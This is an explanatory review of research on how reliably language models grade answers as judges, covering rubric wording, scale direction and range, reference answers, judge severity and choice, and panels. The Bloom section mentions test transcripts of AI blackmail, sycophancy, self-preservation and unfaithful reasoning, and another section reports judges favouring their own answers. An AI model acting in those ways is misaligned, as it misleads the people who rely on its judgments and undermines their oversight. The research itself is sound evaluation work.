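Renumbering the scale, reordering the rubric or adding a typo to the prompt can change a judge's score for the same answer. Such changes can alter many individual scores, but they usually move overall agreement with human graders by only a few hundredths. Reference answers matter much more. A correct one greatly improves a judge's marking of questions it can't answer itself, but a wrong one can be worse than none. Clarifying a rubric can make judges agree more with each other without making them agree more with human graders.

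### One rubric in two forms

Here is the bread rubric from the first section with two sets of numbers. Both forms carry the same meaning.

| What the answer does | Standard form | Reversed form |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the gas, the dough and the oven | 5 | 1 |
| Leaves out the oven | 4 | 2 |
| Explains only the gas | 3 | 3 |
| Is partly right but contains a factual error | 2 | 4 |
| Anything else | 1 | 5 |

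Subtracting a reversed score from 6 converts it to a standard one. The answer "Yeast gives off gas and the dough holds the bubbles" leaves out the oven, so it should get a 4 on the standard form and a 2 on the reversed form, which converts to 6 − 2 = 4. But the judge produces its score as text, and it has probably learned from its training data that high numbers usually mean good things. If it therefore writes 4 on the reversed form too, the converted score is 2.

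Other changes to a rubric also leave its meaning the same. The descriptions can run from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5, and *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) tests this reordering with identical wording. Letters can also replace the numbers.

### Rubric order and score labels

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) tested these variations on five judges, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The standard prompt listed the scores from 1 to 5. Two of the four collections, BiGGen Bench (2,780 answers) and FLASK (2,001), have human scores, and the judges' Spearman correlations with those scores were between 0.49 and 0.57 with the standard prompt. The table shows how much each variation changed these correlations, over the ten combinations of judge and collection.

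| Change to the rubric | Average change | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Listed from 5 to 1 | +0.009 | −0.015 to +0.031 |
| Listed in random order | −0.008 | −0.026 to +0.028 |
| Letters (E to A) for numbers | −0.002 | −0.024 to +0.015 |
| Roman numerals | −0.012 | −0.043 to +0.007 |

These effects are small. The largest in the study was a fall from 0.66 to 0.51, when Qwen3-8B, the smallest judge, read the descriptions in random order. This result came from a collection of only 320 answers, with GPT-4.1's scores as the standard instead of human ones. Against human scores, the same change led to a fall of less than 0.03 for Qwen3-8B.

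Li, Dou and colleagues recommend unconventional scale formats such as descending order, letters or Roman numerals. Descending order improved agreement with human scores in eight of the ten comparisons, but Roman numerals reduced it on average. They don't report repeating the standard prompt, so some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs, which remains even at temperature 0.

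Correlations can also miss large changes in the scores themselves, since they ignore any shift that affects every answer equally.

### Reversing the scale

Counting how many scores change is a more direct test, provided that it allows for scores that would have changed anyway. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, had seven judges score the same texts with a standard scale, with a reversed scale, and with the standard scale again, all at temperature 0. They then calculated

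deficit = (matches between the two standard runs) − (matches between a standard and a reversed run)

where both terms are shares of identical scores, after converting the reversed ones. The results for six of the judges on SummEval's news summaries were:

| Judge | Same score on repeat | Same score after reversal | Deficit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 |
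| gpt-oss-120b | 78.2% | 70.5% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.6% | 75.5% | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 2.7 |

(The deficits come from unrounded figures.) Reversal accounts for far more of Gemma's score changes than of GPT-5.4's, because Gemma almost always repeats its score when nothing changes. The two models look equally robust only if they are compared by the share of scores they kept after reversal, which was about the same.

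Across five collections, the deficit was above zero in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and collection, and above two points in 30. Describing every score in detail didn't prevent it. GPT-4o-mini's deficit was 24.2 points on BiGGen Bench, which has a full description for each score, and 24.9 points on SummEval, whose prompt labels only the ends of the scale.

On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest deficit on factual consistency. Kim and colleagues hypothesise that a judge relies less on the numbers when it can check a text against a source, but the seventh judge, GPT-5.4, had its largest deficit on factual consistency.

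A deficit doesn't show that the standard scores are wrong, because a judge might use a familiar scale well and get confused by an unfamiliar one. However, reversed scores seem to be about as accurate as standard ones. Kim and colleagues also averaged pairs of runs from four open-weight judges on SummEval and BiGGen Bench. Their figures imply that two reversed runs match human scores almost as well as two standard runs, with Kendall correlations never more than 0.009 apart. Reversal therefore changes many scores, but it seems to improve about as many as it worsens.

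Kim and colleagues propose scoring each text twice, once with the rating scale running in each direction, and averaging the two scores. This matched human scores better than a single standard run in 13 of 14 cases, by up to 0.040 in Kendall correlation. Averaging any two runs reduces noise, so the fairer comparison is with two standard runs. Compared with those, mixing directions changed the correlation on SummEval by between −0.007 and +0.003. Most of the benefit seems to come from having a second score, whichever way the scale runs.

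### Choosing the range of the scale

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Twelve graduate students and six judge models scored 150 items, 25 from each of six collections, on all three scales. Both the students and the models could give fractions such as 3.5, so the experiment tests the effect of the scale's range, not of the number of options a grader has.

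They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which treats each score as a sum of an item's quality, a grader's general leniency and a remainder:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between graders + remaining variance)

Unlike Pearson's correlation, the ICC falls when one grader is more generous than another. The generous judge from the first section, which always scored one point above the human, has a Pearson correlation of 1.00 but an ICC of 0.77 (1.7 / (1.7 + 0.5)).

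The ICCs between the average human score and the average judge score were:

| Items | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| STS-B (similarity of sentences) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| MoralChoice (moral decisions) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| ToxiGen (toxic language) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
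| MT-Bench (chatbot replies) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0-to-5 scale did best overall and on four of the six collections. Its lead over the 0-to-100 scale is small, and 25 items are too few to choose a scale for any one collection. The overall ICCs are much higher than those for summaries and chatbot replies, the most open-ended texts here.

The poor result for 0 to 10 is weak evidence that model judges grade worse on that scale, because it may have more to do with the human graders than with the models. The judges agreed with each other slightly better on 0 to 10 (0.950) than on 0 to 5 (0.944) or 0 to 100 (0.947), while the human graders agreed with each other slightly less. Most of the human drop came from the six men, whose agreement with each other fell from 0.904 on 0 to 5 to 0.836 on 0 to 10. Their agreement with the judges also fell, from 0.839 to 0.751. The women's agreement with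 each other barely changed (0.933 and 0.932).

Li, Zhao and colleagues also checked whether a judge gave equivalent scores on different scales. After they rescaled all scores to 0–1, the average ICC was about 0.95 on toxic language but only 0.74 on chatbot replies. Some of that inconsistency must be random because the judges ran at temperature 1, but the comparison included no repeat on the same scale to measure how much.

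Rao and Callison-Burch's *Autorubric* (2026) reports that judges' scores cluster at the ends of ordered scales, which lowers the share of exact matches with human scores. Using fewer options partly helps. So does counting scores within one point of each other as matches, but only by making the test more lenient.

### Typos, line breaks and synonyms

Even trivial edits to a prompt can affect a judge. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, gave seven judges each prompt in four versions: the original, one with typos in five words, one with three extra line breaks, and one with five words replaced by synonyms. They analysed the scores with item response theory, which exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the texts take the place of the students, and the prompt versions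 that of the questions.

The model gives the probability that text j scores at least k under version p:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_p(θ_j − β_pk)))

θ_j is the text's underlying quality as this judge perceives it, which is the same for all four versions. β_pk is the quality at which a text has an even chance of scoring k or more, and α_p is how sharply scores rise with quality. Suppose θ is 1, α is 2, and the threshold for a 4 is 0.5. The text then has a 73% chance of scoring at least 4. If a typo raises the threshold to 1, the chance falls to 50%.

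To measure stability, Choi and colleagues group the texts by the score they received under one version and calculate the variance of θ within each group. They average these variances to get one number for each version, then compare the four numbers:

C_V = standard deviation of the four numbers / their mean

If the numbers were 0.20, 0.21, 0.19 and 0.20, C_V would be about 0.04. Choi and colleagues count a C_V of up to 0.10 as stable. Their second measure, marginal reliability, is the share of variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences between texts rather than uncertainty in the estimates. They look for at least 0.70.

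In the SummEval results below, the first number is C_V and the second is marginal reliability.

| Judge | Relevance | Factual consistency | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.05 / 0.92 | 0.05 / 0.91 | 0.06 / 0.90 | 0.29 / 0.94 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.04 / 0.93 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.60 / 0.89 | 0.06 / 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.25 / 0.91 | 0.07 / 0.55 | 0.21 / 0.89 | 0.09 / 0.89 |
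| Qwen3 235B | 0.09 / 0.89 | 0.08 / 0.66 | 0.09 / 0.91 | 0.16 / 0.92 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.17 / 0.86 | 0.15 / 0.60 | 0.15 / 0.90 | 0.22 / 0.87 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.36 / 0.83 | 0.25 / 0.63 | 0.13 / 0.81 | 0.18 / 0.84 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.17 / 0.92 | 0.07 / 0.78 | 0.15 / 0.92 | 0.15 / 0.88 |

Only nine of the 28 combinations meet both standards, and no judge meets them for all four qualities. All the reliability figures below 0.70 are for factual consistency. Nearly all SummEval summaries are factually consistent, so there is little real difference for any judge to find. This is a simpler explanation for the low figures than a fundamental weakness in the model, which is how Choi and colleagues interpret low reliability.

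C_V has a serious flaw because it doesn't detect a uniform shift in scores. If a typo made a judge mark every summary one point lower, the same summaries would still be grouped together, so C_V would be 0 even though every score had changed. A count of changed scores, compared with the count from an exact repeat of the prompt, would be easier to interpret.

Choi and colleagues also tested remedies on a collection of dialogues. More detailed instructions lowered C_V in most cases. C_V for GPT-4o's naturalness scores fell from 0.28 to 0.10, and to 0.01 when the judge also reasoned step by step. But for GPT-4o-mini, adding reasoning to the detailed instructions raised C_V on all five qualities. Replacing a 3-point scale with a 5-point one raised marginal reliability from 0.57–0.87 to 0.90–0.95. Some of that gain is automatic, since five options carry more information than three. A 7-point scale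 brought no consistent further gain.

### Reference answers

A reference answer can make up for what the judge doesn't know. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected 160 business and finance questions, with answers written by professionals, and added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions. Experts marked each of the 1,200 answers correct or incorrect three times, and the researchers dropped the 14% with no clear verdict.

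Five of the models then acted as judges. They marked answers with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a correct answer written by a person. Since the experts had also marked the judges' own answers, the researchers could separate the questions each judge had got right from those it had got wrong. Cohen's kappa with the experts for pointwise marking was:

| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
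|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | Right | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Right | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
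| Yi 1.5 34B | Wrong | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, every judge agreed with the experts more on questions it could answer correctly than on those it could not, where no kappa was above 0.18. For example, a judge that incorrectly answers that fermentation produces oxygen will pass an answer about bread that contains the same mistake. Pairwise comparison showed the same pattern, but agreement was higher because the task was easier, with one correct and one incorrect answer in every pair. GPT-4o's kappa without a reference was 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.30 on the rest, and a human reference raised these to 0.92 and 0.83.

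A reference answer helps because it is correct, and who wrote it matters less. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the overall kappa across the judges was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers as references and 0.69 with human references. It fell to 0.21 with references that people had edited to contain a mistake, and was 0.50 with reference answers to unrelated questions. A person can therefore check a model's answer instead of writing a reference, but someone does need to check it. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers supplied with their MT-Bench questions were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

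Current models could answer many more of these questions, so fewer would fall into the "wrong" rows. The problem should still arise wherever a judge marks work that is too hard for it. It matters less for essays and summaries, which have many acceptable versions.

A reference answer that deserves less than full marks can also lower a judge's agreement with human graders. Li, Dou and colleagues gave their judges references written to deserve each score from 1 to 5, with the score attached. When the reference had a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges tended to give scores close to that score. Agreement with human scores was generally best with a full-mark reference, and for Qwen3-8B the choice of reference changed the correlation by almost 0.2. The references with lower scores were also worse answers, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the attached score. Attaching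 different scores to the same reference would test that.

### Clearer rubrics, and agreement with whom?

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), could predict judges' verdicts better than chance from the rubric's text alone. This doesn't prove bias, because some criteria are harder to meet than others, and human verdicts might be just as predictable. But vague wording could also contribute, and if judges disagree because they read a clause differently, rewriting that clause should help.

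Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this without using human scores to choose or edit the clauses. Their judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The procedure had four steps:

1. Claude Opus 5.5, acting as editor, splits each rubric into separate clauses. (One of the three rubrics already came as a list of 34 criteria.)
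2. The five judges apply every clause to a fifth of the data.
3. The editor rewrites the clauses on which the judges disagree most, using their reasons and, where possible, examples that all five passed or failed. It rewrites at most five clauses for each quality and never more than half.
4. The judges score the rest of the data with the new rubric.

The data were 400 SummEval summaries, 1,000 HealthBench verdicts on whether a chatbot's medical reply met a criterion, and 360 dialogue replies from USR. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests before the evaluation. They measured agreement among judges with Krippendorff's alpha. For agreement with people, they used Kendall's correlation on SummEval, Spearman's on USR, and macro F1 on HealthBench, which averages how accurately the judges identify met and unmet criteria. Brackets show 95% intervals.

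| Data | Alpha among judges, before and after | Change | Agreement with people, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.577, 0.646 | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | 0.501, 0.494 | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | 0.375, 0.362 | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | 0.681, 0.659 | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | 0.659, 0.685 | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | 0.730, 0.735 | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

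On SummEval, the judges agreed with each other clearly more than before, but their agreement with the experts showed no detectable increase, although the interval includes gains of up to about 0.02. The changes on HealthBench and USR were not significant after correction for the nine planned tests. HealthBench was a weak test because the rewritten criteria covered only 15% of the items.

As a control, the same editor rewrote an equal number of clauses picked at random from the uncontested ones. On SummEval, this left alpha at 0.572, so the gain came from choosing the contested clauses, not from editing alone. Agreement with people was slightly higher with the random edits than with the edits to contested clauses on all three collections (0.516 against 0.494 on SummEval), but none of these differences was significant. Rewriting the whole rubric once, with no information about disagreements,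 changed agreement with people by less than 0.01.

This is probably because the editor doesn't know which meaning the human graders had in mind. Suppose an answer about making bread ends with "and then you bake it". Some judges may count this as explaining the oven's role and give a 5, while others give a 4. If the editor adds to the rubric that any mention of baking counts, all the judges will give a 5. But if the human graders wanted an explanation of how heat sets the dough, the judges will now agree on the wrong score.

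Three of the judges and the editor are Claude models, which might have inflated the gain in agreement. However, average weighted kappa on SummEval rose more among the three small judges (0.578 to 0.654), each from a different company, than among the three Claude models (0.707 to 0.757).

Clearer rubrics made scores more repeatable for some judges but less repeatable for others. On SummEval, the share of repeated scores that differed fell from 10.2% to 5.1% for Gemini and from 24.6% to 21.4% for GPT-6 Luna, but rose from 8.6% to 11.3% for Opus and from 6.2% to 9.2% for Sonnet.

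A criterion's wording can lead a judge to the wrong verdict even when the judge understands the answer. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the reply does not ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a reply containing only questions, correctly explained that it should fail, and then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation. Stating the criterion positively might avoid this error, but Han and Kim didn't test that. They recommend using disagreement among judges to find unclear clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

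## How much does the choice of judge model matter?

Switching to a different judge model can change a score more than rerunning the same one does. Two judges can rank essays about equally well and still score them 200 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. Larger and newer models often judge better, but not on every task, and many models favour their own answers. A panel of models helps less than its size suggests, because different models make many of the same mistakes.

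### Severity and spread

A severe judge is the opposite of the generous judge in the first section. A judge can also use too little of the scale, so that good and bad answers get similar scores. Here are five invented answers, marked out of 10 by a human grader and two invented judges:

| Answer | Human | Severe judge | Narrow judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4.5 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 6 |
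| D | 7 | 5 | 6.5 |
| E | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Answers that pass at 6 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Answers that pass at 7 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Both judges' scores correlate perfectly with the human grader's, but the judges often pass fewer answers. Adding 2 points to each of the severe judge's scores corrects this. No fixed addition works for the narrow judge, whose scores must be doubled and then reduced by 6.

Rasch models, a simple form of the item response theory described earlier, can estimate a grader's severity. The version in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) compares the probability of a score of c + 1 with the probability of a c:

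log( P(c + 1) / P(c) ) = θ_i − ρ_r − δ_d − τ_c

θ_i is again the quality of the text, and ρ_r is the severity of grader r. δ_d is how hard it is to score well on dimension d, such as coherence, and τ_c is how hard it is to get from c to c + 1. Suppose the terms other than severity add up to 0.5. A grader with a severity of 0 is then 1.65 times as likely to give a 4 as a 3 (e^0.5), while a grader with a severity of 1 is only 0.61 times as likely (e^−0.5). Each grader has one severity for all texts, so the model can't describe the narrow judge.

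Judge models differ widely in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human graders and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below them. Choosing between the two by correlation would miss this 219-point gap, because all 12 judges had similar Pearson correlations with the human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56 (0.50 for Llama and 0.53 for Sonnet).

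Sunkavalli also used four sets of English essays, each scored by two trained people. The two people's averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while those of the harshest and most generous of 11 judge models differed by 15% to 33%. A group of 11 will naturally have a wider range than a pair, but the standard deviation of the judges' severity was still 8 to 15 times the estimate from the human pairs.

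A judge's severity matters most when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600 on the Brazilian exam, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, taking the human scores as correct. Sunkavalli then measured Nova Lite's average error on 100 essays with human scores and corrected for it. Wrongful fails dropped to 10%, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result. Most of the benefit came from the first few human-scored essays. Averaged over the judges, the typical error fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 of these essays and to 160 with 100. The remaining error comes from disagreements about particular essays, which a correction for severity can't fix.

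Even a small difference in how strictly judge models score can change how many correct answers they fail. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (Zhao and Li, 2026) compared GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen (Alibaba's Qwen) on 996 short science answers, scored from 0 to 4. The models' scores correlated at about 0.90, and their averages were at most 0.17 points apart. With a pass mark of 3, however, Qianwen wrongly failed 125 of the 250 correct answers, compared with 77 for GPT and 73 for DeepSeek. It also wrongly passed fewer answers, so its overall accuracy was only slightly lower (83.0%, against 84.5% for GPT and 84.0% for DeepSeek). Lowering Qianwen's pass mark to 2.5 reduced its wrongful fails to about 53, but so many more wrong answers passed that its accuracy fell to 79.8%.

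### Size, version and the ability to spot errors

Some judges are far better than others at finding errors that are hard to see. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges on tasks where a program could check their verdicts. When the judges had to say whether a piece of code would pass a given test, accuracy ranged from 46% for Gemma 3 4B to 97% for GPT-5. When they had to say whether an answer followed a simple instruction, such as a ban on commas, accuracy ranged only from 81% to 91%. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89% on that task, higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 84%.

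Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, looked at size and release date separately. Their eight main judges were four Qwen3 models, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2. They also used two other models, GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro, for reference. The table shows how often the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, and the best judge on each collection, matched the labels:

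| Collection | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (419 pairs designed to mislead) | 46.3% | 67.8% | 90.0% (GLM-5.1) |
| PandaLM (894 pairs) | 77.9% | 76.9% | 85.7% (MiniMax-M2.7) |
| Chatbot Arena (1,997 pairs) | 62.5% | 68.8% | 74.2% (mimo-v2-pro) |
| Judge's Verdict (200 answers, three grades) | 59.5% | 53.0% | 68.0% (GLM-5.1) |

Larger models did better on two collections but not on the other two. Yang and colleagues compared neighbouring models 18 times, and only two differences were significant after correction for multiple tests. Both were between Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, where accuracy on LLMBar rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. No MiniMax release differed significantly from the one before it, and accuracy on the pairs never changed by more than 2.2 points from one release to the next. This is weak evidence about new releases in general, because the four MiniMax releases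 came from one company and followed each other closely.

The more accurate judges were also less biased. On LLMBar, swapping the two answers changed 32.0% of Qwen3 1.7B's verdicts but only 11.7% to 14.7% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. The newest MiniMax model, M2.7, had the 14.7% rate, so a newer release is not necessarily less biased. Harmless padding influenced Qwen3 1.7B in 54.7% of cases and the MiniMax models in about 13%.

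A new version can also be much harsher or more generous than the old one. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays:

| Change of judge | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

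Sonnet 4.6 ranked the essays slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 did, with a correlation of 0.53 against 0.51. But weighted kappa, which also penalises differences in severity, fell from 0.36 to 0.25. If a school changed from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 in the middle of a year, its pupils' scores would fall by 133 points with no change in their writing. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five changes, while the smallest needed about 100. Keeping the old version isn't always possible. Sunkavalli could no longer use Sonnet 4 after the provider restricted access to it during the study.

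### Bloom's judge tests

Gupta and colleagues compared judge models for Bloom, their behaviour-testing tool. A Bloom judge reads a transcript and scores the strength of the behaviour being tested from 1 to 10. The researchers hand-labelled 40 transcripts from across that range, covering 12 behaviours such as blackmail and sycophancy, then had 11 models (12 according to an appendix) score the same transcripts.

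Claude Opus 4.1 agreed best with the human labels, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Gupta and colleagues considered most of the other judges acceptable, but found OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini less suitable. They also sorted the scores into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). Opus and the human labels agreed most consistently on the low and high transcripts. The researchers found no systematic error in the few cases where one score was low and the other high. Some of these transcripts were highly technical, and others showed borderline behaviour.

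The repeatability test used sets of 50 transcripts, and each judge scored every transcript five times with caching prevented. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied widely, especially for self-preservation and unfaithful reasoning. GPT-5 varied more without extended reasoning, and more on transcripts with higher average scores. Noise at high scores can affect Bloom's main result, the share of transcripts that score at least 7, because a transcript near that threshold can count as an example of the behaviour in one run and not in the next.

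The researchers refined the judge's prompts by reading transcripts and correcting the errors that Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made, and they name this as a likely reason for those models' success. Prompts tuned on GPT-5's errors might have helped GPT-5 in the same way. A change of procedure can suit one model and not another, as summarising before scoring did with GPT-4o and Llama.

Forty transcripts are also too few for a precise ranking. Opus's correlation has a 95% interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.92, and Sonnet's has one of roughly 0.57 to 0.86. Choosing transcripts from across the scale probably raised every judge's correlation, since obvious cases are easy to rank. Both companies have released newer models since December 2025, so the test's method is now more useful than its ranking of judges.

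### Judges that favour their own answers

A model that ranks its own answer first may be biased, or its answer may really be the best. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes this problem in its review of earlier work, some of which mixed bias with real differences in quality. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, got round it by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer:

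bias = (average rank from the other judges) − (rank from the answer's own model)

In one study, eight models each answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers to every question, without seeing which model had written them. The first two columns below are calculated from the study's published averages. Rank 1 is best, so a positive number means that the model ranks its own answers higher than the other models do.

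| Judge | Own answer's rank, from others | Own answer's rank, from itself | Bias in ranks | Bias in scores (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 1.4 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
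| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The size of this bias isn't directly comparable between judges, because some had less room to rank their answers higher. The other judges already put Opus's answers at about 2.0, so its bias could be only about one place, and it was 0.97.

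GPT-5.6 Terra moved its own answers up by more than two places in the ranking but scored them 0.75 points lower than the other judges did. A severe judge can produce this result by marking its own answers harshly and other models' answers even more harshly. Ansari and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the ranks.

Hiding the names did little to prevent the bias. On 200 of the questions, the researchers labelled each answer with its author, and the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The judges are probably responding to style or content that matches their own idea of a good answer. Removing the rubric also made little difference, with a bias of 1.26 places on 100 questions. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places. The doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so the researchers can't yet tell whether a model overrates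 its own answers or the other models underrate them.

Pombal and colleagues measured self-preference on some of their tasks by using a program to check the judges' verdicts. They counted how often a judge wrongly passed criteria that an answer had failed, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by its average rate for unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the coding task, GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, so it rarely passed anything wrongly, but its ratio was 20. When the researchers grouped the answers by how hard they were to judge, the ratio was between 7 and 15 in three groups and 0 in the easiest. On the simple instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the effect was statistically clear for only two.

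They also tested the judges on HealthBench's medical replies, using the majority verdict of five judges as the standard. GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 extra points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9, after allowing for each judge's general leniency. The two Llama judges and the two Claude judges showed no self-preference by the ratio. However, the five judges used to set the standard included one Llama and one Claude model, which could hide some self-preference.

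On the simple instructions, self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparison than with yes-or-no criteria. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced it but did not remove it. A simpler precaution is to use a judge from a different family than the model that wrote the answers.

### When a panel helps

Averaging several judges removes the errors that differ between them but not shared ones, such as scoring too harshly. Eleven of Sunkavalli's 12 judges scored below the human average, so a panel of all 12 would still score about 88 points too low.

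The same applies to errors on particular answers. Suppose k judges have errors with the same variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

Var = (kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²) / k² = σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

With n independent judges, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judges the panel is worth:

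n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

As k grows, this approaches 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.4, no number of judges is worth more than 2.5 independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority vote of 100 people set the correct label. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2, independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Some items were ambiguous, but even on the clearest ones the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

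The majority vote also had little or no advantage over the best single judge. On the main collection it was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for Qwen3 32B. On the other three it was 2.5 to 6.5 points behind. This comparison slightly favours the single judge, because identifying the best judge requires correct labels. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the main collection, so the panel was a better choice there than a judge picked at random.

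Judges from different companies still made correlated errors. The correlation was highest between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. A panel with the best judge from each of the seven families was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, slightly less than the full panel. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar.

Kohli's tasks all had a fixed set of labels, and errors may overlap less in open-ended grading. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found similar overlap in comparisons of chatbot answers, where ten open-weight judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. In Zhao and Li's short-answer data, all three models were wrong about the same 89 answers, whereas independent errors would have produced only about a dozen shared mistakes. Some of the 89 may have doubtful labels. The average of the three models was right 84.3% of the time,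 compared with 84.5% for GPT alone.

Weaker members can also make a panel worse, as they did in the survey by Gu and colleagues. Suppose a strong judge's errors have a variance of 0.2, a weak judge's have a variance of 1.0, and the correlation between their errors is 0.3. If their scores are averaged, the error variance is (0.2 + 1.0 + 2 × 0.3 × √0.2)/4, or 0.37, nearly twice the strong judge's own. A panel is therefore most useful when its members are about equally good and make different mistakes. Repeated votes from one judge tend to contain the same mistakes. In Yang and colleagues' test, errors in repeated votes had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models.

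### Judges that discuss their scores

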